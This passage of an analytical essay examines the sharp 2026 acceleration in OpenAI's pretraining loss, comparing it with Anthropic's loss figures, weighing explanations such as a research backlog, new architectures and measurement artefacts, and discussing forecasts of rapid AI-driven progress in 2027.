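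The objection seems right about the kind of skill involved. Leading a large project means deciding what to build and which problems can wait, and nobody finds out for months whether those decisions were good. Reinforcement learning has the most trouble under these conditions. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four, as the forecasters would expect, but larger budgets and more training on software tasks could explain that without any general planning skill.

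Planning, coherence and recovery from mistakes improved together, and fairly steadily, on tasks that a program can check. Progress was less even on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of them, depending on the benchmark. Models' ability to judge their own work when there is no test to run seems to be developing separately. Besiroglu's list of missing abilities didn't include it, which supports Erdil's warning that each advance reveals something nobody had thought to list.

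## The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Reasoning and agency improved a great deal in 2024 and 2025, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026 the loss began to fall several times faster. Researchers normally expect loss to fall smoothly, so this change is a rare chance to see what can speed up progress.

### What OpenAI measured

Companies rarely publish their pretraining losses, because competitors can use the figures to see how they compare. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) said he hoped the figures would help developers agree on common limits to the pace of AI progress.

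The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69.

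OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain count 13 models in the published data. Some of the values appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article. The last column gives e^(−L), a typical probability that a model with loss L assigns to the right token.

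| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The increase from 40% to 47% compounds over a text, so GPT-6.2 Astra would give a typical 100-token passage about 1.6 million times the probability that GPT-4o would.

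Pachocki thinks this number is central to AI progress. In his view, modern AI's techniques for particular abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because a good predictor lets a program store likely text in very few bits. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would fit into about 180 kilobytes using GPT-3.5's predictions, and about 137 kilobytes using GPT-6.2 Astra's.

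This view attributes most abilities to one process, as Byrnes does, but developers already use that process and keep improving it, so the view fits neither of the two accounts. Pachocki also accepts that letting a model write out its reasoning doesn't lower its log-perplexity. Since o1 scored far above GPT-4o at the same loss, "harnessing" must include some very large improvements.

### Why a speed-up was unexpected

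Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. At the new pace, the loss falls as much in nine months as it did in five years before.

A scaling law of the usual form, L = E + A·C^(−a), leads one to expect the opposite. If compute grows g-fold a year, the loss falls each year by about

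a · ln g · (L − E)

The last factor is the reducible loss, which shrinks as the model improves. If compute grows at a steady rate, the loss therefore falls more slowly over time. Suppose a = 0.05, compute grows fivefold a year, and the reducible loss starts at 0.50. The loss at first falls by 0.040 a year. After four years, the reducible loss is 0.36 and the loss is falling by 0.029 a year.

Under the same formula and assumptions, a fall in loss of 0.022 a year corresponds to compute growing 2.4-fold a year, and a fall of 0.156 a year corresponds to compute growing about 500-fold. No company has increased its training compute that fast, but more efficient methods could substitute for part of that growth.

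The numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published the exponent or the floor for its code. With an exponent of 0.10, the growth would be about 22-fold a year instead of 500-fold, which would still be much faster than usual.

### Two years of research at once

The faster fall may have a fairly mundane explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and could apply two years of ordinary research all at once, on far more chips than its previous models had used. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the bend in METR's graph.

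gw also checks whether the later models could have followed so quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining seems to have come five or six months after Spud's. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves time for a few successive increases in scale, especially if the runs overlapped. gw calls this the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it in its analysis.

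The longer record fits this quite well. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by about 0.15 in three years and eight months, or 0.04 a year. Under the assumptions above, compute and efficiency together would produce this fall if they grew about sevenfold a year. But training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, and older estimates of algorithmic progress multiply that by almost three, for a total of about fourteenfold a year. So OpenAI's progress in pretraining doesn't look unusually fast over the whole period, and the years of almost no improvement may be the stranger part of the curve. This conclusion also depends on the floor. If the floor were 0.60 instead of 0.41 and the exponent stayed the same, the average growth would be about 35-fold a year, which would look unusually fast.

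Methods that help more at larger scale, as the Transformer did, would make such a catch-up especially abrupt. A company that collected these methods for two years and tested them only on small models would see a modest gain from each, then much larger gains when it trained a big model.

According to Mowshowitz, pretraining began to improve with GPT-5.3, but GPT-5.5 still scored about the same as GPT-4.5. If so, most of the fall came after GPT-5.5, late in 2026. A backlog of finished research doesn't easily explain this timing, because most of its value should have appeared in the first large model that used it. gw's further increases in scale or new discoveries made during the year could explain the delay.

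If gw is right, the drop in loss came suddenly even though the methods arrived gradually. The difficulty of making a large run work held OpenAI back, and Besiroglu describes similar problems that developers meet at each new scale.

### Better methods and help from AI

A new architecture at OpenAI may also explain part of the faster fall. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped Transformer, which reuses layers to do more computation per token without adding weights. Such a model could plausibly predict text better than an ordinary model of the same size, but OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with and without the loops. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, seven months after the bend, so looping can explain only the later part of the fall unless earlier models used it too.

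Anthropic has given stronger evidence that methods matter more than the size of the final training run. Most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. He added that compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

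This supports what the stepwise account says about experiment compute, and counts against using the largest training run to forecast new abilities. Anthropic has a reason to publicise the figure, because it wants lawmakers to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. But the statement is specific, and Anthropic knows how much compute its own models took.

The third possibility is that AI systems are themselves improving pretraining. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports Pachocki as saying that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms. This is a poor explanation for the start of the speed-up, because a model released in February 2026 depends on research from 2025, when AI tools were much weaker. OpenAI's own use of coding tools also rose steeply only after July. AI could have contributed more to the models of late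 2026.

### Whether the measurement is at fault

Toby Ord, who had earlier analysed the returns to reinforcement learning, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might come from how the company measured the loss. The test data are code, and recent models train on more code than older ones. Shifting the training data towards code would make the loss on code drop quickly, even if the models had improved much less at predicting other text.

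Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* partly tests whether code can stand in for text in general. Ivanov measured how well the pretrained versions of 19 open reasoning models predicted web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and Ivanov's main findings hardly changed when only one kind was used. Code therefore seems a reasonable stand-in, at least for open models. But OpenAI's sample comes from a single company's codebase, and Ivanov also found weaker correlations between individual datasets. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

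The losses in the earlier part of the curve may also not be comparable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 under the old system. The change would then have hidden about two years of progress at the old pace and made the later speed-up look larger than it was. But a change in 2024 can't explain why the loss began to fall faster in 2026.

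On 4 December, Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing the losses of Anthropic's models since Claude 1. Because this data comes from another company, it is the best check on OpenAI's graph. The figures below come from 机器之心, and the scores use Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
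| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. Anthropic's loss fell by 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.025 a year from then until Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year, 2.4 times the first rate, between April and November 2026.

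Anthropic's curve also gets steeper in 2026, but by much less than OpenAI's. Even the 2.4 may be too high, since it depends on an unreleased model, which a company has before it would normally go on sale. METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of OpenAI's fit. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, the loss fell by only 0.013, hardly faster than in the year before.

Neither a peculiarity of OpenAI's code nor its failed training runs can explain a speed-up at Anthropic. The comparison suggests that progress accelerated moderately at both companies, and that something specific to OpenAI accelerated its progress further. gw's backlog is the most natural candidate for that additional factor.

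### Why broad scores did not bend as sharply

If most abilities come from lower loss, a sevenfold faster fall in loss should bring faster gains on capability indexes. METR found no matching acceleration in the ECI or in its own index, the MCI.

Ivanov's results help show how large the acceleration should have been. In open models, the ECI score at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% range from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. About 52% of the improvement therefore came from something other than lower loss, such as better post-training, and 48% went with the loss. If the loss had fallen seven times as fast and everything else had continued as before, the total would have risen

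0.48 × 7 + 0.52 = 3.9

times as fast. Nobody could have missed a change that large. But Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models, and OpenAI's loss had been contributing very little to its progress before 2026. If it contributed a tenth, the index would have sped up only 1.6-fold, which would be hard to make out in nine months of data.

METR proposed another explanation on 5 December in a research note, which gets less review than METR's usual reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the explanation as the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

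The idea makes sense if a benchmark score depends on two things. One is how good the model is at each token it writes, which the loss measures fairly directly. The other is how much the model gains from writing thousands more tokens. Reasoning training greatly increased that gain in 2024 and 2025, while the loss was flat. If this improvement slowed in 2026 just as the loss started to drop, benchmark scores could have kept rising at about the same rate.

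If this explanation is right, the bend should be clearer when models have to answer immediately. draganover collects evidence that, among finished models answering without written reasoning, those with lower pretraining loss perform better. OpenAI has published this relationship for its own models. If scores without written reasoning sped up in 2026 as much as the fall in loss did, that would support METR's hypothesis.

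In 2026, pretraining loss dropped abruptly while broad scores rose fairly steadily. Emergent abilities show the opposite pattern, in which loss falls smoothly and the score on some task jumps. A sudden change in loss is therefore a poor guide to changes in scores, and vice versa. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. Anthropic's figures support this, since Claude's score rose by more than ten points between two Sonnet models with the same loss.

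### Which abilities appear at which loss

Pachocki linked abilities to points on the loss curve. At a loss of about 0.99, models could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91, they could make good use of written reasoning, which later led to the o-series. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

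In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where" on this graph. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin found the same problem in the strong claim about scaling. Anyone can mark abilities on a curve after they have appeared. In his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70, Pachocki doesn't say which abilities will appear, and according to 杨, he thinks people don't yet have tests for them, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the forecast.

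The objection is strongest against using loss to decide when a model becomes dangerous. It doesn't refute the idea that lower loss brings new abilities, or rule out more modest forecasts, such as those in which researchers extrapolated from hints to predict a score on a known test.

Pachocki also notes that nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is due to text being unpredictable. That part is a floor that the loss can't go below. Near the floor, a small drop in total loss would be a large part of the reducible loss, and he thinks it could bring a great increase in intelligence. How much progress a drop represents therefore depends on where the floor is. If it were 0.60, the fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the reducible loss, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 13%.

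### The forecast of an avalanche in 2027

AI systems have begun to help design the training of their successors, and Pachocki writes that this could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one AI had already brought to mathematics. He also worries that methods for monitoring and aligning models won't keep pace.

Dwarkesh Patel had made the same comparison nine days earlier. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he moved his forecast to 2030, citing AI's quick advance in mathematics as a major reason. He also expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel wrote before OpenAI published its losses, so he wasn't reacting to the bend.

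Mathematics is a good precedent for pretraining in one respect, which is that a computer can check the results. An AI system can try a change to pretraining and measure whether the loss went down. Unlike a proof, however, a change that works in a small model still has to be confirmed at full size, which takes chips and weeks of waiting. In trials of automated research so far, agents have also been much better at adjusting known methods than at inventing new ones. But AI looked limited in mathematics too, shortly before its rapid advance there, so the agents' current limits are only weak evidence that pretraining will be different.

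An avalanche of this kind would make gradual progress harder to distinguish from a breakthrough. It might consist of hundreds of modest methods, as in the stepwise account, arriving within a few months instead of over a decade. It would also need large data centres to run the AI researchers and their experiments, unlike the discovery on a few chips that Byrnes has in mind.

### Data that would separate the explanations

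Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. If the new models fell on the same curve as the old ones, extra compute would explain the whole drop in loss. If they fell below it, that would mean OpenAI's methods had improved, and the distance from the curve would show by how much.

Even that wouldn't show when the methods appeared. Most of them would date from 2024 and 2025 if gw's explanation is right, but the important ones would date from 2026 if the cause was an algorithmic advance or help from AI. OpenAI could settle this from its own records. It could also train one model with its 2024 methods and 2026 compute, and another with its 2026 methods and 2024 compute, to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs and to find out how much the methods depend on scale. Davidson has asked companies to publish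 data on their algorithmic progress, as evidence on whether automated research could accelerate itself.

Both companies could address Ord's concern by measuring all their models on the same recent public text and reporting the loss per character, which doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Pachocki also wants a way to compare losses across laboratories.

The next few models will provide some evidence even without any of this. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the pace since February 2026, its successors would reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 in March. At the earlier pace, they would reach those losses in spring 2028 and spring 2029. If gw's explanation is right, the fall will slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of old ideas and its spare chips. If the loss keeps dropping at the recent rate through 2027, OpenAI must be finding new methods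 much faster than it used to.
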